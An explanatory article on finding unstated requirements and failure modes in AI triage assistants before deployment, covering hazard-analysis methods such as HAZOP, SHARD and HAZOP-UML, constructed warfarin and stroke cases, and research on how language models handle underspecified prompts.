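# Finding unstated requirements and failure modes in AI systems before deployment

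## Unstated requirements, hazards and clinical triage: the basic terms

Developers usually test a system before release against a specification, the document that records what the system must do. A system can pass every test and still do something that its users, operators and developers regard as plainly wrong, because nobody thought to write down the relevant condition. Requirements engineering and safety engineering both study such gaps. The first deals with how developers find out what a system has to do, and the second with how systems injure people and how to prevent it. Their methods now matter for conversational AI in medicine, above all for triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Patients describe symptoms to a triage assistant in their own words, and a wrong answer can delay emergency care.

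### A constructed case

The following example is invented. A health service commissions a triage assistant that talks to patients by text. Its clinicians write 300 test cases, and the assistant gives the agreed level of urgency in all of them. In one case, a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, has hit his head. Even a light blow can cause bleeding inside the skull in someone taking warfarin, so he needs a prompt hospital assessment, and the assistant sends him to hospital.

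After launch, a woman writes that she has knocked her head on a cupboard door. The assistant asks whether she passed out, vomited or has trouble seeing, and whether she takes blood thinners. She answers no to everything, because she thinks her evening tablet is for her heartbeat. The assistant advises rest at home. When she then asks whether she can take her warfarin tonight, the assistant tells her to follow her prescription. The next morning, her daughter finds her drowsy and confused.

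Any triage nurse would have stopped when the patient mentioned warfarin. But nobody had recorded that the assistant must reconsider its advice when a patient later mentions something that would have changed it. Every test case had supplied all the facts before asking for the answer.

### From requirement to harm

A requirement is a condition that a system must meet, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Requirement*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), quotes a similar definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO): a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". "Generally implied" covers custom and common practice, so under this definition the rule about late information was a requirement from the start, though not a "specified" one. According to another ISO note that ERA reproduces, satisfying customers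 can mean meeting expectations that are neither stated, implied nor obligatory.

An unstated requirement is one that stakeholders would endorse if asked, but that is missing from the specification, the tests and the prompt. Stakeholders are patients, clinicians and anyone else the system affects. The prompt is the set of plain-language instructions that developers give to a language model.

Safety engineers use a causal chain to describe how such a gap leads to injury. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, describes a chain in which a fault leads to a failure, then a hazard, then harm. The table applies this chain to the constructed case and adds the term "deviation", which several analysis methods are based on. Analysts look for deviations using guidewords, which are prompts such as "no", "late"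 or "other than".

| Term | Meaning | In the constructed case |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect or omission that may cause a failure | The design has no step that leads from a later question back to the urgency decision |
| Deviation | A departure of an action or a flow of information from what the design intended | The mention of warfarin never reaches the urgency decision |
| Failure | The event in which the system does not do its job | The assistant lets "rest at home" stand |
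| Failure mode | The specific way in which a component or function fails to do its job | Advice stays unrevised after new information |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions | A patient with a possible bleed is at home and believes that she needs no care |
| Harm | Injury to the patient | The bleed grows overnight and treatment starts late |

Whether a hazard leads to harm depends on luck and on other people. Most patients in this position would have no bleed, and some would have a relative who rings for help. The same failure could therefore recur many times before anyone came to harm, so a health service that relies on injuries to reveal its missing requirements will be slow to find them. Aftab distinguishes preventive controls, which stop a fault from causing a failure, from mitigating controls, which stop a failure from causing harm. Here, checking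 every incoming message against a list of risky drugs would be a preventive control. A standing instruction to get help at once if drowsiness sets in would be a mitigating control, and it would have protected this patient even though nobody had foreseen the failure.

The definition of failure is less settled than the table suggests. Aftab defines a failure as the observable event in which a system deviates from its specified behaviour. Taken literally, this means the assistant did not fail, because it did everything in its specification. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives an older definition, under which a service also fails when the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". Only this wider definition covers unstated requirements. However, somebody must then judge what the function really was,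 and after an accident almost any omission looks like a requirement that everyone had always held. Asking stakeholders before release partly guards against that hindsight.

### Why testing against a specification cannot find its gaps

A test pairs an input with an expected result, which the tester takes from the specification. Let *S* be the set of written requirements and *R* the set that stakeholders would endorse. Tests drawn from *S* can show that the system violates a requirement in *S*. A requirement in *R* but outside *S* has no expected result to compare with, so a reply that violates it either passes or never comes up in testing. The score of 300 out of 300 therefore gave almost no information about late-arriving facts, and 3,000 more cases in the same format would have added none.

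Testers sometimes notice odd behaviour that no test covers. They are using their own sense of what the system is for, which comes from outside the specification. Structured methods of hazard analysis try to prompt this kind of noticing deliberately.

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification covers. They attribute it to an environment too complex to describe in full, a system too complex to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. The last of these seems the most important for triage. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) points out that a person who sets out to drive from York to London fills in the details on the way. A health service can likewise tell an experienced nurse to "work out how urgent this is" and rely on her to fill in the rest.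 When software takes over her task, somebody has to decide those details, and any they miss are left undecided.

AI Clinician, one of the cases Burton and colleagues examine, recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It works from 48 variables in the electronic record. Some fluid losses never enter that record, so the system may suggest more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much. Developers who let a model learn the behaviour no longer need to write it all out, but they still need to know what behaviour they intend so they can show that the model has learned it.

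### Where unstated requirements come from

Experts know some requirements that they never mention. Requirements engineers call this tacit knowledge, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". *Unknown knowns* (2011), the abstract of a panel at a requirements-engineering conference, gives four reasons why such knowledge stays hidden. People may withhold it for their own advantage, fail to see that it is worth mentioning, be unable to put it into words, or not realise that they have it. The nurse who stops at "warfarin" probably fails to see that her habit is worth mentioning. She thinks of it as simply listening, so she would be unlikely to bring it up in a workshop, though she would confirm the rule at once if somebody described the case.

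*Knowns and Unknowns*, a field report by Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), shows that a large, cooperative group of experts can attend workshops and user tests and still leave out how they actually work. The researchers studied DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships and was replacing the software its surveyors use. The developers had consulted users a good deal by ordinary standards, with a three-day workshop for 50 surveyors and then user tests every two or three months. The researchers interviewed nine people and spent more than 80 hours shadowing seven surveyors. They found that surveyors rang colleagues to discuss problems and ignored the chat function built for that purpose. Surveyors also relied on gut feeling and constantly rearranged their work as conditions changed, yet in interviews they described a simpler and more orderly job. The study covered one company and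 had no comparison team that skipped the observation, so it cannot show how much the observation improved the software.

Better interviewing helps only to a degree. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, note that an interview can seem successful while important requirements stay undiscovered. In their study of 43 interviews about consumer apps, untrained interviewers with an AI aid asked 3.43 follow-up questions per topic, compared with 1.15 for trained interviewers without one, but they covered fewer topics (9.6 compared with 14.5). The procedure also removed topics that the interviewer had rated as unfamiliar, where one would expect to find missing requirements. Experts may also describe their own reasoning fluently but incorrectly. Burton and colleagues warn that clinicians who explain how they decide may be rationalising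 after the fact.

Other requirements are missing because nobody has considered the situation. Suppose that a girl of 14 types in her grandmother's symptoms, the answers suggest a stroke, and the assistant has to decide how to tell a child this. Clinicians have no existing rule for this, so they have to work out an answer when asked, and they may not agree on it. *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* describes an attempt to learn from experts which changes in a person's computer use might be early signs of dementia. There was confusion over terms and limited consensus in the workshops and questionnaire, which produced only a partial model. Cases like this make it harder to define a requirement as something stakeholders "would endorse", since the answer may depend on which experts the analyst asks and how.

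Some requirements also cannot be stated yet, because the facts behind them do not exist or nobody has discovered them. Before 2020, no triage specification would have treated a sudden loss of smell as a reason to suspect a dangerous new infection. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements elicitation*, a survey of the field, call "unknown unknown" requirements the most difficult question of all. However, the label is too broad to be a good guide. Sporsem and colleagues use it for things they found by watching, such as a reporting tool that worked technically but had awkward menus, so surveyors did not use it as its designers had planned. A systematic analysis before release can find a situation that people have merely overlooked, but the only way to handle a disease that does not exist yet is to watch the system after launch and amend the specification.

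### Triage levels and the two ways to get them wrong

Triage assigns each patient to one of a few levels of urgency. Hospital emergency departments commonly use five. Services that advise people at home often use about four: an ambulance or emergency department now, a clinician the same day, a routine appointment, or self-care. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more. Researchers have measured both in current chatbots.

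Under-triage delays treatment, and in a stroke, a severe infection or a bleed inside the skull, the delay can cause permanent harm. Over-triage affects other people as well as the patient. The patient has a wasted journey, a night of worry and, in some countries, a bill, while people with real emergencies wait longer in a fuller waiting room. Patients who have had several false alarms may also stop following the advice.

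A single accuracy figure hides this difference. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 20 have an emergency, and an assistant sends each user either to the emergency department or elsewhere. Assistant A misses 4 emergencies and sends 50 other people to hospital needlessly, so it is right 94.6% of the time. Assistant B misses none but sends 250 needlessly, so it is right 75% of the time. Compared with A, B catches 4 more emergencies and sends 200 more people to hospital needlessly, or 50 for each additional emergency caught.

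Whether that is a good trade depends on how the two harms compare. Let *U* be the harm of missing an emergency, *O* the harm of a needless visit and *p* the probability that a given patient has an emergency. Sending the patient to hospital has the lower expected harm when *pU* is greater than (1 − *p*)*O*, that is, when *p* exceeds *O*/(*O* + *U*). If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. This calculation treats *O* as fixed, although it rises as the emergency department fills up. But any assistant that gives triage advice behaves as if it had such a threshold, and if its developers never discussed the ratio of *U* to *O*, that ratio is an unstated requirement.

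### Pipeline agents and generative agents

The same gap takes a different form in each of the two main designs for conversational systems. A pipeline agent, as Aftab describes it, passes every message through a series of components. A language-understanding component assigns the message an intent (a predefined category of purpose) and extracts values for slots (the predefined pieces of information the task needs). It would turn "I am looking for a hospital in the city centre" into the intent *inform* and the slots *care type = hospital* and *area = city centre*. A state tracker updates the slot values from turn to turn. A dialogue policy then picks the next action from a fixed set, either by hand-written rules or by choosing the action a trained model rates most probable given the conversation so far. Finally, a generator turns the action into a sentence, often by filling in a template. Voice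 systems add speech recognition at the start and speech synthesis at the end.

In a pipeline agent, an analyst could locate the error in the constructed case. The agent would label the last message with the intent *medication question* and the slot *drug = warfarin*, the policy would select the stock answer about prescriptions, and no rule would pass the drug's name back to the head-injury questions. A pipeline agent has finite lists of intents, slots and actions, so a team can go through them one at a time and ask what happens if each item is missing, wrong or late. Traditional hazard analysis needs such lists, and Aftab's catalogue of failure modes is for pipeline agents.

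A generative agent has no such lists. It uses a large language model, which writes each reply word by word from the developers' prompt and the conversation so far. The model might connect the warfarin with the blow to the head, since both are in that text, but it might miss the connection on another run or when the patient uses a brand name for the drug. The failure happens only some of the time and no single branch of a script contains it, so an analyst has to examine other units, such as the exchange, the clinical task or the handover to a human.

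The missing requirement is also harder to detect afterwards with a language model. When a message matches none of a pipeline agent's intents, the agent typically falls back on a stock reply, and the log can record that it did. A language model usually writes a fluent reply even when its prompt doesn't cover the situation, and nothing in the transcript shows that an instruction was missing.

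## What a language model does when a requirement is left out

When a prompt omits an essential requirement, several valid but inconsistent replies are usually possible, and the model generates one of them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this underspecification in *What Prompts Don't Say*. For example, a triage prompt might contain only "Work out how urgent the problem is and advise the patient where to get care". If a patient has a twisted ankle, an assistant could comply by telling them to rest at home, by also listing the signs of a fracture, or by first asking how old they are. Because the developers of the triage service never decided between these replies, the one a patient gets depends on how the model's makers trained it.

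A language model's default behavior is often what the developers would have wanted, which is one reason they leave so many requirements unstated. How far they can rely on those defaults is an empirical question.

### How often models meet requirements that nobody stated

Yang and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. One requirement for travel advice was "mention visa rules for the destination". Some requirements came from prompts that developers had already published. For the rest, they had GPT-4o brainstorm likely failures and criticise the outputs of smaller models, then kept the requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important. They built an automatic check for every requirement, either a short program or a language model following a written plan. A person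 reviewed 1,095 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them on average.

Each test prompt stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements and omitted the rest. The researchers rotated the selection, so they could measure how often outputs met each requirement with and without it in the prompt. Across GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, outputs met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often on average when the prompt omitted it. But in 41.1% of cases, the outputs met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time.

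Within that average, models met 70.7% of omitted formatting requirements at this level, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only in certain situations (a weather warning, for example). Safety rules in triage are mostly conditional, such as those for patients who take a blood thinner or users who are children, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. A repeat of the experiment on health advice and lesson planning found an overall rate of 25.1%. Developers also seem to state the wrong requirements. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts without being told to, and only 14.3% of those requirements were conditional.

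Developers commonly find the missing ones by reading outputs until something looks wrong. Yang and colleagues calculate how much reading this takes. Let *a* be the probability that a requirement applies to a given input, *v* the probability that the output then violates it, and *n* the probability that the reader notices. To find the gap with 95% probability, a developer must read

*N* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *avn*)

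outputs. If the requirement applies to a fifth of inputs, the model violates it half the time and the reader never misses a violation, *N* is 29. Now suppose that the warfarin rule applies to 1 conversation in 100, the assistant breaks it in 30% of those, and a reader notices half the breaches. The developers would have to read about 2,000 transcripts, and do it again for each new version of the model.

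### A default that disappears

Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but 22.9% of cases got worse. The rate at which outputs met a requirement fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. In health advice and lesson planning, the shares were 4.3% and 2.3%. Updating GPT-4o from the May 2024 version to the August version made product descriptions 48% less likely to be easy to skim. When the prompt changed, the rate at which outputs met unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as the rate for stated ones.

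Losses of this size are uncommon for any single requirement. But a triage assistant may depend on a hundred unstated requirements, and at these rates an update would make it much worse at meeting four to six of them, without any indication of which.

This could happen to the assistant in the constructed case. Its developers never told it to list warning signs when it advises rest at home, because the model already did so in 197 of 200 sample replies. The supplier then releases a new version trained to give shorter answers, and only 128 of 200 replies list the signs. All 300 test cases still pass because they compare only the level of urgency, which hasn't changed. If the service advises 1,000 people a day to rest at home, the number who aren't told the warning signs rises from 15 to 360. Being told those signs would have protected the woman on warfarin. A written requirement with its own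 check would have exposed the drop before release.

Medical disclaimers may be a real example. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) studied them across model generations in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. Morton reports in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that disclaimers in answers to patients' questions about these exams declined significantly between 2022 and 2025 and are now rare. The figure depends on what counts as a disclaimer, though. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* gives a figure of 99%, but that includes any advice to see a professional.

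A default can also disappear without a model update. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* examined answers to questions about low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions, but in only 28% when the question included an image. For three leading models, the rate fell from at least 84% to zero. Only 50 answers involved images, so the figures are rough, but a team that had tested only text would have had no reason to expect the drop.

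### Why a longer prompt does not solve the problem

Writing every requirement into the prompt is only a partial remedy, because models meet each one less reliably when there are many. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. In health advice and lesson planning, the average fell from 95.0% to 78.5%.

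Some of the loss comes from competing requirements. In about 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered compliance with the other by more than 5 points. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made the model less likely to describe error handling. Compliance also fell for requirements that had no obvious conflict with another. GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3 points in the longer prompts.

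These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones can probably follow longer lists, but better instruction-following won't remove conflicts between requirements. A frightened patient needs both a short reply and every relevant warning sign, so somebody has to decide which signs to leave out.

Software that rewrites prompts automatically gave inconsistent results until the researchers supplied it with a score for each requirement. Performance then rose by 4.8% on average. One version, which searched for the best subset of requirements to state, shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The requirements it left out included many that the model met anyway.

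There are good reasons to leave a requirement out of the *prompt*, but it should still be in the specification and the tests. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a full set of requirements with a check for each, running all the checks whenever the model or prompt changes, and then deciding which requirements the prompt needs to mention. This means eliciting requirements even where the model behaves well today, because a team can't monitor a behaviour it hasn't identified as important.

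### When every sample shares the same mistake

Running a prompt several times might reveal missing requirements automatically. If the prompt leaves something open, the answers should differ, and the differences should show what was left out. Several code-generation tools rely on this idea. ClarifyGPT, for instance, samples several programs for the same task, runs them, and asks the user a question if their results differ.

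Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the assumption with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used three sets of programming tasks, plus versions of those tasks whose descriptions other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs per task. Two programs counted as the same reading of the task if they gave identical outputs on every test input. Richter and Papadakis call it semantic collapse when all ten programs share one reading, and they call the collapse detrimental when that reading is also wrong.

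One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The task's hidden tests required the largest *whole* number, but the models repeatedly returned the largest number of any kind, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the problem.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Detrimental collapse, original descriptions | Rate with underspecified descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
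| HumanEval+ | 164 | about 3% or more | 1.07 to 3.67 times as high |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 10–16% | 1.45 to 5.53 times as high (23–55% of tasks) |
| LiveCodeBench | 182 | 18–32% | 0.92 to 1.00 times as high |

MBPP+ gives the clearest evidence about missing requirements. GPT-4.1-mini settled on one wrong reading in 11.1% of the original tasks and 32.3% of the incomplete versions. LiveCodeBench is weaker evidence because its problems are hard and underspecifying them further made almost no difference. Many of the failures on LiveCodeBench may be ordinary errors that the model makes consistently.

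Disagreement between samples carries some information, since it was 2.79 times as high on average for underspecified tasks, but agreement can mislead. Richter and Papadakis simulated ClarifyGPT's procedure, using a language model that knew the intended program to play the user. On the incomplete MBPP+ tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 32.7% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it reached with the original descriptions. But the share of tasks with a consistent wrong answer also rose, from 32.3% to 48.7%. The questions could address only differences between samples, so a question might settle an edge case while all the samples kept the same basic misreading.

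Taking more samples reveals further readings, but slowly. It takes about 300 samples per task to be 95% confident that any reading not yet seen has less than a 1% chance of appearing in the next sample. For the MBPP+ tasks, Richter and Papadakis put the cost of this at over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten samples per task.

Tests written by a model can have the same blind spot. For *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) built 40 programming tasks that each left one choice open, such as whether to count from zero or one. Three models wrote 600 test suites for these tasks, and 42.7% of the suites had no test that could distinguish the two readings. Mitsui also cites a more encouraging result from VeriMed, a system that translated 64 medical device requirements into formal logic five times each. The translations differed for 12 requirements, so resampling can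 reveal some ambiguity in medical text, but it gave no signal for the other 52.

None of these studies ran the equivalent experiment on triage conversations, and free text is harder to compare than program output. But if an assistant answers the warfarin question the same way ten times, that is evidence of a stable default and little evidence about whether clinicians would accept it.

### Whether more capable models will infer what people mean

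Perhaps a good enough model won't need every requirement written down. Yang and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, met unstated requirements about a fifth more often than Llama 3.3.

Progress since then has been uneven. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks, each with requirements that a user would expect but not mention. For example, a model asked to "delete old documents to free up space" should keep files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks. GPT-5 did so in 44.9%, its successor GPT-5.1 in 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 in 33.7%. The absolute scores mean little, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The drop from GPT-5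 to GPT-5.1 is more troubling for anyone who expects each release to infer unstated requirements at least as well as the last.

The models in that test could not ask the user anything, but models that can ask don't always do so. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that, in 100 sessions per model on underspecified office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

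*τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) tested four models on recommending books to a simulated customer, keeping each request fixed and changing only the point at which the customer revealed its details. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only frontier model of the four, succeeded at least 99% of the time when the customer stated everything at the start. When it had to ask for some of the details, it succeeded in only 42–46% of trials, the lowest rate of the four, and in 40–49% of trials it drew out none of the missing details. The researchers then added one instruction, which said that the user might have unstated requirements and that the model should ask about them first. On the tasks where they tried this, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose by 59 percentage points, and all four models reached at least 93%.

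This result can be read as supporting the objection, because a single general sentence replaced a long list. Developers of capable models may therefore need to write far fewer instructions than Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest. But someone first had to realise that "ask before recommending" was a requirement, and the most capable model needed that instruction most. Asking well was also easy in this task, because one broad question was enough to get every detail the customer was willing to share. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting was insufficient in their experiments, because models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

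Patients are harder to question than simulated book buyers. The woman in the constructed case answered no, in good faith, when asked about blood thinners. The health service has to decide other requirements, such as how many needless hospital visits to accept for each emergency caught. A more capable model might guess better what health services usually want, but its developers would still have to ask this health service whether the guess was right.

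## Deviations: asking how each exchange could go wrong with guidewords

A triage nurse would confirm the missing rule about warfarin once someone described the case to her, but someone has to think of the case first. Guidewords are a systematic way to find such cases. An analyst applies a guideword, such as "late", to a step of a design and asks whether the resulting deviation could happen and whether it could hurt anyone.

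### HAZOP

The original guideword method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work that H. G. Lawley published in 1974 for the chemical industry. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued a guide to the method as standard IEC 61882 in 2001 and a second edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, in 2016.

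A study starts with a team whose members know different aspects of the system, such as its design, operation and maintenance. They divide the design into nodes, each with a function, and list the parameters that matter at each node, such as temperature, pressure and flow in a chemical plant. The 2016 edition of the standard uses the terms "properties" and "characteristics" instead, but Primatech's *comparison of hazop application guide* treats these as equivalent to parameters.

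The team then goes through the guidewords for each parameter. "More" applied to temperature means the temperature is too high, and "reverse" applied to flow means product is flowing backwards. For each deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes guidewords as a way to stimulate ideas and start discussion, so it does little harm if two of them lead to the same deviation.

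The table below is based on Guiochet's version of the IEC list. The examples are invented. In each, a triage assistant has sent a patient to hospital and should now send the hospital a summary of the conversation.

| Guideword | Meaning | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing that the design intended happens | The hospital gets no summary |
| More, less | A quantity is too high or too low | The summary gives a higher, or lower, temperature than the patient reported |
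| As well as | The intended thing happens, with something extra | The hospital also gets another patient's summary |
| Part of | Only some of the intended thing happens | The symptoms arrive without the list of medicines |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | The summary says that the patient takes no blood thinners, when she does |
| Other than | Something quite different happens instead | The hospital gets a request for a repeat prescription |
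| Early, late | The timing is wrong by the clock | The summary arrives when a doctor has already seen the patient |
| Before, after | The order of events is wrong | The assistant sends the summary before asking the patient's permission |

The example for "before" can reveal an unstated requirement even if nothing malfunctions, because the developers may never have decided whether the assistant needs permission.

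### Adapting the guidewords to software

Software has no pressures or pipes, but information flows between its parts. SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a variant of HAZOP for these flows, and its usual source is a doctoral thesis by Pumfrey (1999), *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*. As Aftab explains, SHARD treats each flow as a service, which means the delivery of a piece of information with a particular value at a particular time. Its five guidewords cover the ways in which a delivery can go wrong:

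- omission: the information never arrives
- commission: information arrives when nothing required it
- early: it arrives sooner than intended
- late: it arrives later than intended
- value: it arrives with the wrong content

This list has a logic that HAZOP's lacks. If a service is just a value delivered at a time, it is hard to think of a faulty delivery that the five words don't cover. However, "value" then has to cover everything from a mistyped digit to a misleading paragraph of advice, so it doesn't help analysts decide which of these errors to look for.

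The analyst starts from the system's outputs and works backwards, because it is easier to see which deviations matter when their effects are already known. Each flow has its own table. The analyst also records harmless deviations, so a reviewer can tell them apart from ones nobody considered. One person can apply SHARD alone, which takes less time than a full HAZOP.

HAZOP-UML, which Guiochet and others developed for robots that work close to people, takes its parameters from diagrams. The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a standard notation for designing software. One of its diagrams, the sequence diagram, shows the messages between a user and a system as arrows, in order from top to bottom. Guiochet identifies five attributes of a message that can deviate:

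- its place in the order of messages
- its timing by the clock
- its sender and recipient
- any condition that must hold before it goes out
- its contents

Each attribute has its own guidewords, which together give up to 29 questions for every message. When a patient messages her weight to an agent, for example, the questions include whether she might send it before the agent asks, whether someone else might be typing, and whether the number might be too high.

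Analysts also apply guidewords to the conditions that must hold before, during and after a task. Guiochet illustrates this with MIRAS, a project on a robotic walking frame that helps elderly patients to stand up. One condition is that the robot is in front of the patient. With the guideword "no", the condition becomes that the robot is not in front of the patient, who may then fall when trying to stand.

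In the MIRAS project, a safety analyst and robotics experts also held a less structured workshop for a preliminary hazard analysis, an early attempt to list the main hazards. HAZOP-UML found every hazard that the workshop had found and added others. In Guiochet's table of results, the workshop accounts for only 6 of the 16 hazards. The workshop missed, for example, the possibility that the robot would get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The evidence is modest, because it comes from one project and the method's own developers made the comparison, but it suggests that experts overlook things in a meeting that they would recognise in a written scenario.

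### An insulin dose in pounds

Aftab applied HAZOP-UML to a prototype agent that calculates insulin doses for women with gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy. It is a pipeline agent with a single task. It asks for the patient's weight and trimester until it has both, and then calculates

total daily insulin = weight in kilograms × *k*,

where *k* is 0.7 in the first trimester, 0.8 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Developers can easily verify this calculation. But the weight comes from the language-understanding component, and the calculation accepts whatever number it receives.

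Aftab's table lists three deviations for the message giving the patient's weight. With "less", the number is misread, such as 7 instead of 70. With "as well as", the patient adds that she feels tired, and the agent mistakes this for a new request and loses track of the task. With "other than", the patient gives her weight in pounds while the agent assumes kilograms. Applying "other than" to a message's contents was also the most productive combination in one of Guiochet's projects, on a factory robot. It suggested 112 deviations, and the analyst could interpret 98 of them.

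For a woman in her third trimester who weighs 70 kg (about 154 pounds), the formula gives 63 units of insulin a day. If the agent reads 154 as kilograms, it calculates about 139 units, 2.2 times as much. Aftab records the effect as a gross overdose and severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). A nurse could see that the patient did not weigh 154 kg, but the agent has no such check and would make the same mistake with every patient who gave their weight in pounds.

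Aftab rated severity with a risk matrix from the UK's National Health Service, which combines severity with likelihood. Data on likelihood are often sparse this early, so the first ratings rely mainly on severity. Of the six published deviations, only the confusion of units got the top rating, "catastrophic", and the other five were "major". Aftab then grouped the deviations into two hazards: an incorrect dose, which was rated catastrophic because of its worst case, and a failure to give any dose.

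Six of the seven resulting safety requirements address the incorrect dose. The agent must ask for the weight in kilograms and confirm the values with the patient before it calculates. The language-understanding component must score at least 95% on F1, which combines the share of true values it finds with the share of its extracted values that are right. The component's training data must include both metric and imperial units, and it must handle uncertainty robustly. Developers must also test the calculation thoroughly.

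Some of these would do little to catch a weight given in pounds. If the agent asks "Your weight is 154, is that right?", the patient will say yes, so the confirmation helps only if it includes the unit. Extracting "154" from "I'm 154" may count as correct in the F1 score. Aftab also mentions a check that rejects clinically implausible values. It would probably stop a weight of 7 kg but not one of 154 kg, because some pregnant women weigh that much. Asking for kilograms is the most direct remedy, although some patients will answer in pounds anyway. The other requirements are still worth keeping because they address other deviations. A team could, with little effort, check each catastrophic deviation against its proposed remedies in this way before relying on them.

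Aftab writes a safety case for the agent, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. A diagram breaks the main claim down into smaller ones until each rests on evidence such as a test report. No evidence supports the claim that the agent handles its own uncertainty robustly, because the prototype has no mechanism for doing so. Aftab therefore marks this claim as an "undeveloped goal", which shows readers that the agent could still extract a wrong but plausible value with high confidence.

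Aftab describes this missing mechanism as a final defence against errors such as the one with pounds, but it would probably help only sometimes. If a patient types "154 lbs" and the component has rarely seen pounds, it may detect low confidence in its reading. If she types only "154", the component reads the number correctly, and nothing in the input lowers its confidence.

Aftab also suggests that a less formal analysis might have missed the confusion of units. That is possible, but the thesis doesn't compare the two kinds of analysis, and a pharmacist might well have thought of the problem unprompted. The table does use numbers to link the deviation to the hazard and the requirements, so anyone who later proposes dropping the question about kilograms can look up why it is there.

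### Five questions about one triage message

SHARD's shorter list is convenient for examining a single piece of information. In the constructed example below, a patient with sudden weakness in one arm tells a triage assistant when the weakness began. It may be a sign of a stroke, and doctors need the time of onset because they can give some stroke treatments only in the first few hours. By design, the urgency decision should have the correct time before the assistant gives any advice.

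| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Suggested requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The decision gets no onset time | The patient woke up with the weakness | The assistant treats the case as less urgent | If the onset is unknown, ask when the patient was last well, and treat the weakness as recent |
| Commission | The decision gets a time that the patient never gave for this symptom | The patient said "since Monday" about a cough, and the assistant applies it to the arm | A new weakness looks several days old | Record which symptom each time refers to |
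| Early | The assistant settles the onset time before the patient has finished | She says "just now", then remembers dropping a cup at breakfast | The hospital works from a time that is hours too recent | Let later statements change the recorded time |
| Late | The onset time arrives after the advice | The patient mentions it only while asking about something else | Advice to book a routine appointment stands | Reconsider the advice whenever new information would change it |
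| Value | The decision gets the wrong time | The patient types "an hour ago" and comes back to the conversation three hours later | The recorded onset is three hours too recent | Convert relative times to clock times and read them back |

The requirement in the "late" row was missing in the case of the woman who took warfarin. The developers could have found it by applying "late" to the flow of information about medicines. An analyst can ask what happens if that information arrives late without knowing anything about warfarin, but needs a clinician to explain why the answer matters.

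The requirements in the last column are only proposals. For instance, treating every weakness of unknown onset as recent would increase over-triage, and clinicians and the health service have to decide whether to accept that.

The table could also miss errors that arise when someone else types for the patient. Suppose a son is typing for his father and gives the time he found him, which may be hours after the weakness began. An analyst might think of this error under "value", but the word does not suggest it. HAZOP-UML's questions about a message's sender would be more likely to bring it to mind. Guiochet's analyst did not need those questions in the factory-robot project, which involved one robot and one person, but relatives often speak for patients in triage.

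### Guidewords for machine learning

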